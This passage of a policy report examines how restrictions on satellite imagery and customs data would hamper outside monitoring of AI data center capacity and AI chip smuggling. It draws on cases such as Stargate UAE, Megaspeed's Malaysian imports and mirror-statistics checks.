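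The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, yet one of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits help catch these mistakes. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity. These plans may change, so images are better evidence of what the builders have installed. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, Epoch had six estimates of the power each building uses, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

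### Construction and operation

An analyst can follow construction using much less detailed images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses free images to follow a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the UAE. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the data center's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

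The study's author had worked on Epoch's project, so the study isn't an independent test of Epoch's method, but it shows that free images are enough to check a company's claims about progress. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of charts based on Epoch's data, uses only free Sentinel-2 images. At 10 m per pixel, they are sharp enough to show the data halls, the substation and the bare ground where the next building will go.

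Analysts need much sharper images to tell whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts checked a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, by looking for water vapour above the towers, cars parked outside, and coloured smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. From these signs, the analysts judged that one building was running by 12 May 2026 and another by 18 August. That nearly doubled their estimate of the site's IT power, from 87 to 170 MW.

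### A cooling tower in pixels

The Google building in Omaha is a convenient object to measure. A fan 5.5 m across covers about 24 square metres, and a tower with two of them side by side must cover at least 60. Air-cooled chillers have many smaller fans. The table uses assumed sizes of 1 m across for each of these fans and 200 by 100 m for a data hall.

| Object seen from above | Pixels at 0.3 m | Pixels at 2 m | Pixels at 10 m |
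|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall, 200 by 100 m | about 220,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Cooling tower with two fans, 11 by 5.5 m | about 670 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Large fan, 5.5 m across | about 260 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Small chiller fan, 1 m across | about 9 | 0.2 | under 0.01 |

At 0.3 m resolution, an analyst can count the large fans and measure their diameter. At 2 m, the old limit for American images of Israel, a cooling tower is a blob of 15 pixels. The analyst might still count seven blobs in a row, but could not measure the fans or be sure the blobs were cooling towers. At 10 m, the tower is smaller than a pixel, though the hall is still easy to see.

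A limit of 0.4 m, like the one that now applies to Israel, would do less harm. A large fan would still cover about 150 pixels, but a small one would cover only five. The units at Abilene have 24 fans each, and an analyst could easily miscount them. Epoch AI recommends images of 0.3 m or finer for identifying cooling equipment, while the Federation of American Scientists puts the threshold for most other features, such as generators and substations, at 0.5 m.

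### What each form of restriction would remove

Government restrictions would affect the monitoring of data centers very differently from the monitoring of a war.

| Restriction | Following construction | Estimating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Detail limited to 0.4 m | almost no loss | harder at sites with small fans |
| Detail limited to 2 m | little loss | only a rough guess from the building's size |
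| Delay of 24 hours or 14 days | almost no loss | almost no loss |
| Sharp images withheld for months | possible with free 10 m images | no new estimates from cooling equipment |
| Outside monitors excluded as buyers | possible with free 10 m images | depends on foreign vendors |
| Free images no longer published | gaps between purchased images | little direct loss |

A short delay in releasing images would do little harm to monitoring because data center buildings change slowly. Google's third building in Omaha took about 20 months from foundation to operation, and a 14-day delay is roughly 2 percent of that. Analysts already work with images older than 14 days. When Epoch AI updated its Omaha entry in September 2026, its latest sharp image was almost four months old. The entry for Horinger relied on an image 11 weeks old. Cost is a likely reason, since the Federation of American Scientists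 found that a recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

A delay in releasing images could matter more if an AI agreement required a party to switch a data center off. The cooling fans can stop or start within a day, and two weeks of unauthorised computing might be a serious violation. But even without a delay, a picture taken every few months could hardly verify a shutdown. A monitor would need frequent, sharp images or sensors inside the building.

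Withholding images for longer does more damage to the capacity estimate. Planet's hold on images of Iran lasted almost four months, counting from the first images it covered. If a similar hold on every vendor's sharp images of Horinger had begun on 13 May, an analyst relying on cooling equipment would still have put the site at 87 MW in late August, about half the later estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record grows by about a third in four months, nearly as much as the usual error in an estimate.

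Analysts could correct the historical record once a vendor released the images. That would be enough for an economist studying investment, but it wouldn't help a government that wanted to respond before a hidden site trained a prohibited model.

### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Proposals for verifying AI agreements generally assume that satellite images will be available. Even before the recent restrictions, researchers disagreed about how useful the images would be. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it was hard to determine the number, type or power use of chips from satellite images. Epoch's results partly address that objection, but identifying the type of chip still requires other evidence.

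*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists satellites under national intelligence operations, rates their feasibility as high and estimates that they could be ready in less than a year. It warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects satellite and aerial images, including infrared, to help find hidden sites, especially alongside inspections. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use remote sensing as an independent check on declared sites, "without requiring ground access". The draft notes that even public images show the power lines serving very large industrial plants.

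Six of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and state that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed", so their analysis excludes any imagery restrictions that a government or vendor might impose.

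This simplification is reasonable for the United States and China, which have spy satellites that no vendor can switch off, but much less so for a smaller country, a newsroom or a new international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear inspections. An AI agency could set up a similar team, but it would probably have to buy most of its high-resolution images. Some of its vendors would be licensed by governments whose data centers it was checking. An agreement could require parties not to interfere with those sales, but none of these proposals seems to have worked out such a rule.

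Estimates of what satellites can find also differ. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doubts that analysts can always find even those unless they already know where to look. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites under 100 MW. The 10 MW figure may be realistic for an intelligence agency that searches a whole country and follows up on every suspicious building, but it looks optimistic for outside monitors, who depend on news reports and documents to choose which locations to examine.

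### Who could restrict images of which sites

No government appears to have restricted satellite images because they showed data centers. American companies sell such images openly. In June 2026, Vantor advertised them to financial firms and data center operators, with a gallery of sites in the Virginia suburbs of Washington (Vantor, 2026). The possibilities below are therefore inferences from existing laws and contracts.

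Epoch AI buys most of its satellite images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, through the reseller SkyWatch. The US government would struggle to justify a formal shutter-control directive to Vantor over a single building that Airbus can photograph just as well. It could still make an informal request, as it did over the Middle East, or write a restriction into its contracts with Vantor. France could restrict Airbus under its own law. If both governments acted, Epoch would lose its main suppliers of sharp satellite images.

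Aerial photographs could replace some of those images inside the United States. Several of Epoch's clearest pictures come from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft and so isn't subject to satellite licences. In spring 2025, a flight over an xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, revealed 35 gas turbines. The company had been offered permits for 15, and it began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Similar flights over Inner Mongolia would need China's permission.

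China's limits on publishing sharp images apply within China, so to stop Vantor or Airbus from photographing its data centers, Beijing would have to pressure the companies or their governments. It has more control over documents. For one of the Horinger buildings, Epoch AI relied partly on a local government announcement that the builders had filed completion papers. It also adjusted its capacity estimates using a published figure for how full the area's server racks were. Officials could stop releasing such announcements and figures.

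Satellite images matter more when there are no documents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power. It cites satellite images, the cooling model and information about chips, but no permits or company disclosures. Without sharp images of the site, Epoch could update little of that estimate, whereas an American site would still have air-quality permits. Globaia counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 then in Epoch's database, and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

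The United States and France therefore have more power than China over public images of Chinese data centers, but they have little reason to use it. Western governments generally want to know more about Chinese computing, and published estimates let them discuss it without revealing secrets. The US government has a stronger motive to hide American sites, especially any that do military work. Restricting images of those sites wouldn't hide much from the Chinese government, because Chang Guang's Jilin-1 satellites can photograph the United States as easily as China. An outside monitor might be able to buy Jilin-1 images, but the Chinese government could influence which ones the company released.

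Thermal images would be easier to restrict. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 m, which might show whether a data center is operating. The Federation of American Scientists calls this resolution unique for a thermal satellite. With so few alternatives, a government could block others' access by buying exclusive rights to the images, as the Pentagon did with images of Afghanistan in 2001.

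### The Abu Dhabi campus as a test

The 2026 restrictions covered a region where companies are building some very large data centers, though they were not aimed at those sites. The biggest is a campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42, with a planned capacity of 5 GW according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, will mainly serve OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that this phase will provide about two million H100-equivalents by early 2028, more than any site in the database provides today.

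Epoch did stop tracking the site closely. Its entry, updated on 23 November 2026, contains one sharp satellite image, taken on 16 November 2025, which shows two partly constructed buildings. The entry lists no later observations and gives the type of cooling as unknown. Epoch forecast that both buildings would be running by December 2026, with 200 MW of IT power, by comparing their progress in that image with the data center in Ajman.

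The restrictions may not have caused this gap. The last image was already almost four months old when Planet first delayed its Gulf images on 6 March, and Epoch doesn't explain why it has no newer one. It may have spent its money elsewhere. Epoch doesn't name Planet among its suppliers, and Airbus, which kept selling images of the region, could probably have supplied a new image of the campus.

Vantor may have been less willing to supply images of the campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, places the campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Vantor could well have applied its limits on areas where US forces operate, but there is no public record of it refusing an order for such images.

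Monitors could still have used free Sentinel-2 images to follow construction. None of the four zones where Bellingcat found European delays seems to include Abu Dhabi, and even a 24-hour delay would hardly matter for construction. The images could show whether the roofs were finished and whether builders had cleared land for more halls, but not the fans that Epoch needs for its cooling model. Estimating capacity from cooling equipment required a sharp image, which Epoch didn't have. The test therefore gives the pixel calculation only limited support.

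Meanwhile, the public had to rely on people close to the project. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) illustrated its report with a picture from the Emirati state news agency. In The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, people familiar with the matter said work on the campus had continued during the war. G42 told Reuters in September the project was progressing as planned. These accounts may all be true, but the images of Ajman showed why they need checking.

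### Data centers as military targets

Governments have a real security reason to restrict some images of data centers. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which said it had not been publicly known.

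The images monitors need to count a data center's cooling units could also help an attacker target the units, and a data center that loses its cooling has to shut down. Delaying the images by 14 days wouldn't protect this equipment, because it doesn't move. Limiting resolution to 2 m would hide more, but it would also make the capacity estimate little better than a guess.

Withholding American vendors' images would probably not have protected the Abu Dhabi campus, since Iran already had the location, its own satellites and images from China. The case for withholding images is stronger when the attacker is a group without those resources. Even then, a government could restrict images of a single site during an attack and release them afterwards, instead of restricting images of a whole region for months.

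Private directories have already restricted access to data center locations. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* carries a notice that the company has removed addresses and coordinates in several Middle Eastern countries from public view because of the "current geopolitical situation". Paying subscribers can still see them. Baxtel's *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Data Center Market* has a similar notice. Neither notice mentions a government order. Researchers use such directories to find sites before they look for images, so the restrictions mainly affect researchers who can't pay. An attacker with a modest budget might be able to subscribe.

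The UAE may make the campus harder to monitor without restricting any images. According to The Straits Times, officials are considering spreading most of the later construction across the country, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Dividing the full 5 GW into 100 MW sites would create 50 sites, each around the size at which Epoch begins to miss data centers. Underground computers would still need power and a way to release heat, so some equipment would probably remain visible. But analysts could no longer count a row of cooling units beside a large hall, and even the sharpest image might not show how much computing was underground.

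## How trade-data restrictions would affect tracking of AI chips

An underground data center still needs chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and exporters have to declare them to customs when they leave. Trade records can therefore show who bought the hardware, from whom and at what price, which satellite images can't.

Outsiders mostly want to know whether AI chips are reaching China, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

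### Codes that mix AI servers with ordinary computers

No HS code is reserved for AI chips. The code depends on how far assembly has gone when the goods cross the border.

| Product | Usual HS code | What else has this code |
|---|---|---|
| Bare processor chip | 8542.31 | processors for appliances and cars |
| Circuit board or external graphics unit | 8473.30 | computer parts in general |
| Graphics card | 8471.80 | gaming cards and other computer units |
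| Server, or a full rack of servers | 8471.50 | PC motherboards with a processor |

Even the longest national tariff codes don't separate AI hardware from ordinary computer parts. In its March 2026 ruling *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection accepted the ten-digit code 8471.50.0150 for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of the company's most powerful AI chips. The agency's July ruling, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026), gave a small PC motherboard the same code.

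Importers also choose different codes for similar goods. HS Code Atlas' *Product Classification Guide*, a commercial reference, warns that importers often declare graphics cards as parts. One Malaysian record lists servers with Nvidia H800 chips under code 8471.80, while US customs classifies the GB300 rack under 8471.50.

The US government ran into this problem when it put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026. The tariff covers codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but only for goods whose chips fall within set technical limits, according to EY (2026). Importers must file those goods under an extra line, 9903.79.01, as C.H. Robinson's *Guidance on Section 232 Semiconductor Import Duties for 2026* (2026) explains. Totals for that line wouldn't measure all American imports of AI chips, because the limits are narrow. JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and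 Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives one range as 14,000 to 17,500 in total processing performance, a measure of computing power, and the chips in the GB300 rack are far above it.

### From Taiwan to the buyer

The March ruling describes one common route. Each GB300 rack contains 18 trays with four graphics chips each. The trays go from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers install them in racks with cooling, power and network equipment. The finished racks then go to the United States. US customs treats the rack as Taiwanese for tariff purposes, because the work in Mexico doesn't turn the trays into a new product. Taiwan would record an export to Mexico, while the United States could record an import of Taiwanese goods.

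Other servers take a longer route. The H800 machines in the Malaysian record came from an assembler in California, and their origin is listed as the United States. Counting only Malaysia's imports from Taiwan would miss them, but adding up every country's trade in AI hardware would count the same chips two or three times.

Sales figures would not make up for lost trade data, because chips may never enter the country where Nvidia bills for them. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), but that included some of its revenue from Taiwan and China.

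### Air freight

AI hardware is worth so much for its weight that sellers can easily afford to fly it. Court documents described by The Wire China show that an outsider would see little of such a sale. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each. A baseboard connects up to eight chips, in this case H100s. Hao Global told Lenovo that the chips were for an American customer, but the real customer was in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

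American public records would have revealed none of this, because neither air manifests nor exporters' electronic filings are public. Enforcement agencies can see the filings, but the government withholds them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

Some countries' records do cover air cargo. The Malaysian record of the H800 servers shows that they flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. It lists the names and addresses of both companies, the server model, the type of chip and a value of $25,416,423. That is more than the United States releases about any sea shipment. The gap in air cargo data therefore results largely from American law, and records from the receiving country can fill it as long as they stay on sale.

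### Megaspeed and its suppliers

The H800 record comes from The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. Reporters obtained Malaysian import records for Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix through the data vendor ImportGenius. They found more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Most of it came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington had blacklisted. A reporter who went to Speedmatrix's address in the records found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign.

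Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count at least $4.6 billion of imports, with about 136,000 chips, up to November 2025, according to Thairath Online. That is more than twice the Times's figure. Bloomberg's inclusion of Indonesia and extra months may explain the difference, but so could gaps in either vendor's data.

Nvidia sent staff to Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average price in the customs data. This gap justifies suspicion but doesn't prove smuggling. Unopened servers may sit in a warehouse for months, and American inspectors had found some of Megaspeed's equipment still in boxes in September 2024. US officials told the Times that they suspected diversion to China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

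Stronger evidence of Nvidia equipment in China came in November 2026 from sources other than customs data. Bloomberg (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, who once ran Megaspeed. Documents filed in China describe a GB300 rack there as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The server maker Gigabyte says it shipped its racks to Malaysia under an export license. If these are the same racks, the Malaysian import record would have looked normal.

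The Times returned to Aivres in September 2026. It reviewed thousands of shipping records and found that the company had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, Asia Times reports. Megaspeed was one of Aivres's customers, so the totals overlap. Second-hand accounts of the investigation differ on whether the servers went on to China. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) says they did, while Asia Times says only that they served Chinese customers, who could have used them over the internet.

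Without company names in the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, neither newspaper could have used them to measure Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the about 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. Another 141,000 come from the US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Nearly nine tenths of the listed total therefore depends on two countries' customs records and one US prosecution.

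### Smaller shipments and Chinese documents

Other groups have looked for shipments that go directly to China. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an open-source investigation project, searched Vietnamese and Malaysian export data and found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060. In two of them, a Vietnamese company sent 24 A100 chips to a Hong Kong firm owned by a Chinese electronics manufacturer. A Malaysian freight forwarder sent others to Chengdu on Malaysia Airlines. One label read "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand. The label may have been a disguise or a clerk's mistake. The records named the forwarder but not the supplier.

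The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 such shipments from Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, that would be about 400 chips. Older chips cost less, so the number could be several times higher, but it would still be well under one percent of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so its search would miss chips that a smuggler labeled "computer parts", even if governments kept trade records public.

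The method also works for other destinations. In *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used data from the vendors ImportGenius and NBD to find that the Indian company Shreya exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The specifications available for 998 of them listed H100 chips. According to TechSpot, the servers were worth about $300 million and the exports were legal in India. If the vendors' data came from Indian customs, an Indian newspaper that printed Shreya's quantities and values would have risked prosecution under the 2022 law.

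Chinese documents can show who has the chips after they arrive. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips in half a year of purchasing contracts from universities and research institutes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes a much larger case, in which Chinese tax invoices showed that the company Sharetronic had sold about 300 restricted servers to a Shenzhen firm for $92 million.

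| Finding | Records used | Closure that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's imports, $2 billion to $4.6 billion | Malaysian and Indonesian import records | removal of company names |
| 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China | Vietnamese, Indian and Malaysian trade data | removal of product descriptions |
| 1,111 servers sent to Russia | commercial copies of customs records | an effective ban on their sale |
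| Sharetronic's 300 servers | Chinese tax invoices | an end to outside access |
| Blackwell rack in Shanghai | Chinese loan filings | an end to outside access |

A delay would have done little harm to any of these investigations. The Times published its first Megaspeed story more than 15 months after the H800 shipment. Criminal cases are slow too. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips electronically, points out that American investigators reconstructed recent diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

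### A worked example with mirror statistics

If a government removed company names but kept publishing totals, analysts could still compare its figures with a trading partner's. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, including almost $2 billion in March, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The quarter's exports nearly matched the total for all of 2024.

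Suppose Malaysia had recorded only $2.9 billion of matching imports. This figure and the corrections below are hypothetical, except that the timing correction uses Taiwan's real export rates.

| Step | Amount | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports minus Malaysia's imports | $3,600m − $2,900m | $700m |
| Take freight and insurance out of Malaysia's figure | $30m | $730m |
| Allow for goods in transit when the quarter began and ended | $220m | $510m |
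| Subtract goods sent on to Indonesia without entering Malaysia's import figures | $250m | $260m |
| Subtract servers that Malaysia recorded under another code | $200m | $60m |

The valuation step widens the gap because it lowers the importer's figure. The example also assumes that goods enter Malaysia's records four days after they enter Taiwan's. In March, about $65 million of processors left Taiwan each day, so the last four days' exports, about $260 million, would count as April imports in Malaysia. Goods that left at the end of December would offset only about $40 million of this, at the 2024 rate of about $10 million a day.

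The remaining $60 million would buy about 1,800 chips, enough to interest an investigator. But if the goods took five days instead of four, the timing correction would grow by about $55 million, leaving only about $5 million. Before calling a gap diversion, an analyst would need to see it persist for several quarters and have shipment records to explain it.

Gaps between two countries' records of the same trade can be very large. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) compares China's reported exports to the United States in 2025 with the imports US customs recorded. The gap covers all kinds of goods, and tariff fraud is one suspected cause. Anyone looking for missing AI chips in such totals has to separate them from a lot of other misreporting.

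The opposite error, missing smuggling because the trade records match, is more dangerous. Megaspeed's subsidiary appears under its own name in Malaysian import records, which list the goods as Nvidia products. Even if Taiwan's or America's recorded exports matched Malaysia's imports perfectly, the chips could still leave for China a month later. To catch that, an analyst would have to compare Malaysia's exports with China's imports, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to falsify or skip both declarations.

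### Who could close the records

Malaysia could probably do the most harm to chip tracking with a single restriction, since its trade records contributed to most of the Southeast Asian findings. The Times doesn't explain how ImportGenius obtained those records, so outsiders can't tell whether access depends on an official release or on a less secure source. If the records became unavailable, trading partners' figures could replace the totals but not the names listed in them.

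Malaysia has reasons both to keep its trade records open and to restrict them. Its government wants Washington to see it as reliable. It has required permits for exports of Nvidia chips since July 2025, and it says it is working with the United States and Singapore against smuggling. Open records let outsiders check those assurances. But they also helped expose Megaspeed, and the scandal has hurt data center financing. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled. The government might therefore be tempted to hide importers' names and cite commercial privacy as the reason.

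China has the strongest motive for secrecy, and it controls the documents that can show that a chip is on its territory. In 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which links this to American export controls, found that greater Chinese secrecy had only a limited effect on its own data, but its database covered just 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing performance. Closing tenders and loan filings completely would also cause problems inside China, because public tenders make corruption harder and loan filings let a bank check whether a borrower has already pledged the same rack to someone else. Beijing could avoid those problems by blocking only foreign users, as it did with company databases.

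The United States has little public data on AI chip shipments left to restrict. Its ship manifests hardly cover AI chips, and its air manifests and export filings are already secret. It benefits from open records in other countries, because the agency that enforces its export controls is short of money and staff and can use what reporters find. American companies have more to lose from openness, since it would reveal their customers to competitors.

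Taiwan's monthly trade totals provide a useful early warning, as the jump in March 2025 shows. Taipei could merge the relevant trade codes to protect its manufacturers' business secrets, but it would risk annoying Washington. Taiwan has already reached a framework agreement that may reduce its exposure to chip tariffs, according to JD Supra. Merging the codes would cause a moderate loss of information, because importing countries record the same trade.

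In Singapore, the company register probably matters more than customs data for tracking AI chips. The Times used corporate documents to trace Megaspeed to a shell company whose address was that of an accounting firm. Singapore's government wants a reputation for honest business but is careful not to look like an American enforcement agency. Fortune (2025) reported that when the government opened a fraud case over Nvidia servers in 2025, a minister stressed that the police had acted on an anonymous tip and not at another country's request.

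These incentives may soon apply to other countries. TechSpot reports that Nvidia stopped server makers from shipping its most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules in November 2026. If the trade moves elsewhere, monitors will need records from the new transit countries, and some of those records may never have been available to buy.

### What open records still can't show

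A customs record describes one border crossing. If a company later moves the servers to another warehouse in the same country, or flies them out under a false description, the original record is still accurate but doesn't show where they are now. On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported its chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The first shipments had arrived more than two years earlier, and the ministry presumably had access to far more information than any newspaper.

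Matching paperwork to equipment doesn't always help either. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly then put non-working replicas in storage sites in Thailand, where the manufacturer's auditors saw an inventory that seemed to match the purchase records (Asia Times, 2026). One defendant, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge them. Their rating assumes auditors who can read invoices, warehouse logs and delivery records, most of which a journalist never sees.

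Trade data also can't show what a chip is doing. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, with $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware. Some of the contracts are with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. These documents reveal much more than a customs record, but they don't identify the final users or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely. A server can stay in Malaysia, where its import record places it, while a company in China uses it to train a model.

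## Ways to make monitoring less dependent on any one government

For every source that AI monitors use today, at least one government could limit access. The US government can put pressure on Planet and Vantor, the French government can do the same to Airbus, and EU member states can delay Copernicus data. Malaysia could close the import records that exposed Megaspeed. Monitors can choose and combine sources so that they still have data if one government restricts access.

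### Vendors in several countries

Monitors can open accounts with vendors in different countries before a crisis begins. In 2026, newsrooms that lost access to Planet's images filled some of the gaps with images from Airbus. A group that wanted a sharp image of each of 100 data centers every three months would order 400 images a year, which would cost between $120,000 and $1.2 million at $300 to $3,000 each. Splitting those orders between two vendors would add little to the cost, though ordering every image from both would double it.

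Suppose each of three vendors fails to deliver in one crisis out of five. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent. Suppose instead that in one crisis out of ten, all three honor a government's request to withhold data. If each vendor still fails one time in five overall, it must fail in about 11 percent of the other crises. The chance of losing all three is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10 percent.

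| How often all three vendors honor the same request | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% |
| 1 crisis in 50 | 2.6% |
| 1 crisis in 20 | 5.4% |
| 1 crisis in 10 | 10.1% |
| 1 crisis in 5 | 20% |

In the last row, three vendors give no more protection than one. In the one-in-ten case, adding a fourth vendor that honors the same request lowers the chance of losing everything only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. Replacing one of the three with a vendor that ignores the request lowers it to about 2.2 percent, even if that vendor fails one time in five for its own reasons.

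These rates are invented, and there have been too few crises to measure real ones. In 2026 Airbus kept selling images after Planet and Vantor had restricted theirs, but in late 2023 all three held back images of Gaza without any known government request. Companies with similar customers can reach the same decision separately, so having a foreign supplier does not guarantee access to images.

The best mix of vendors also depends on the site. A Chinese company is unlikely to honor an American request to withhold images of a data center in Virginia, but it would be a poor source for one in Inner Mongolia.

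### Contracts that guarantee access

A monitor could pay a vendor to promise to deliver images during a crisis. Governments already buy something similar when they reserve capacity on a vendor's satellites. A monitor would need far less imaging time but stricter terms. The contract would list the sites, set a deadline for each image and excuse the vendor only if a government gave it a binding written order.

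A vendor that complied with a voluntary request like the one in April 2026 would breach such a contract. American officials who wanted the images withheld would have to issue a formal directive, which a cabinet secretary must decide on personally. The contract could also require the vendor to tell the customer about the directive, where the law allows, and to hand over the images once it ends.

Vendors have little reason to sign contracts that penalize them for withholding images under government pressure. Governments are their main customers, so a penalty large enough to outweigh the risk of displeasing them would probably exceed the value of a newsroom's whole contract. A consortium of universities or an international agency would have more bargaining power. Even then, the vendor might pay the penalty and still withhold the image.

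### Archives bought before a dispute

A vendor cannot easily take back images that a monitor has already downloaded. Images that stay on the vendor's platform are less safe, as Planet's customers found in 2023 and 2026. A monitor therefore needs its own copies and a licence that lets it keep and publish them after the subscription ends.

Storing the images costs very little. An image of a 5 km by 5 km area at 0.3 m resolution has about 280 million pixels. With four colour bands at two bytes each, it takes up 2.2 gigabytes, so a year's 400 images would fit on one ordinary drive. The monitor could also guard against later accusations of forgery by giving a third party a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.

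An archive covers only the places someone chose to photograph, and it goes out of date. If a campus's capacity grew as fast as the record for a single site has, a year-old picture would miss more than half of the current capacity. But the archive would still provide the "before" picture, which no vendor can supply later unless a satellite took it at the time.

### Radar and free public images

If nobody will sell sharp images, monitors can use free images from the Sentinel satellites, which are detailed enough to follow construction but not to count cooling fans. Some companies sell radar images with a resolution of 25 cm or finer. These might show large fans, although strong reflections from metal equipment could make the fans hard to count. Commercial radar operators also face the same government pressure as optical ones.

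An agreement could make the free images more useful with a default rule. If a new hall appeared and its host country blocked sharp images, monitors would assume it held as much computing as a building of that size could. This would give the host a reason to allow better images. The rule would be unfair if another country imposed the restriction, for example if Washington limited American images of a Chinese site.

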